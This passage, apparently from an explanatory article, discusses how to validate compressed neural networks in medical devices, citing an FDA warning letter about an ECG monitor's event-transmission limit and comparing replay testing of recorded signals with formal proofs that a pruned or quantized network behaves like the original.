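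The most serious problem in the letter was a limit on how many events the device could transmit. It could send only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones, after which it stopped sending data for review. Complaints about this limit revealed two deaths, as well as significant arrhythmias that never reached a physician. Inspectors also confirmed 39 cases in which nobody could read a patient's ECG because the device's registration was incomplete. These faults were separate from how the algorithm classified heartbeats, so they could make a device useless even if its compressed network matched the original on every possible signal.

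In October 2024, iRhythm announced that the FDA had cleared design updates to the Zio AT (Philpott, 2024, *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*).

### Proofs or retesting

Retesting the compressed device on patients' recordings might make a proof unnecessary. The developer can replay the original network's validation recordings through the finished device, using a signal generator in place of the electrodes. This tests the converter, filters, chip arithmetic and alarm rule together, and it measures the kind of performance that the standards require. It is also fairly inexpensive, because the recordings already have labels and the test needs no new patients.

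The argument for proofs rests on the word "could" in the FDA's rule. Replaying 30 seizures may show that the compressed copy keeps all 30 alarms, but not that it would still keep them if the noise were slightly different. A proof can show this for the noise it covers. Software can also attempt the proof automatically after every round of compression, and a failed attempt sometimes produces a specific signal for a neurologist to inspect. Manino and colleagues go further and hold that neural-network software must be proven correct before anyone uses it in safety-critical systems, though their own tests show that the tools are still far from able to do this.

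But a proof around recorded windows depends on the same recordings as the replay, and random sampling can test the same noise almost as well. For most pruned and quantized copies, such a proof probably adds little to a thorough replay. It is most useful when the margin is small and the worst case matters.

The case for using proofs is stronger when compression is exact, because the guarantee then extends beyond recorded windows. A proof that the compressed model gives the same output as the original for every signal would be a good reason to conclude that compression could not affect clinical performance.

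The proof would have to hold in the chip's own arithmetic. Deleting a neuron that always outputs zero is safe in an integer network, because adding zero never changes a total. Folding an always-active neuron into the next layer is harder to prove safe, because it creates new weights that the device has to round again. A developer could therefore quantize the network first, validate the 8-bit version on patients' recordings, and then delete only the neurons proven to always output zero. The resulting network would match the validated one bit for bit, although it might not be much smaller.
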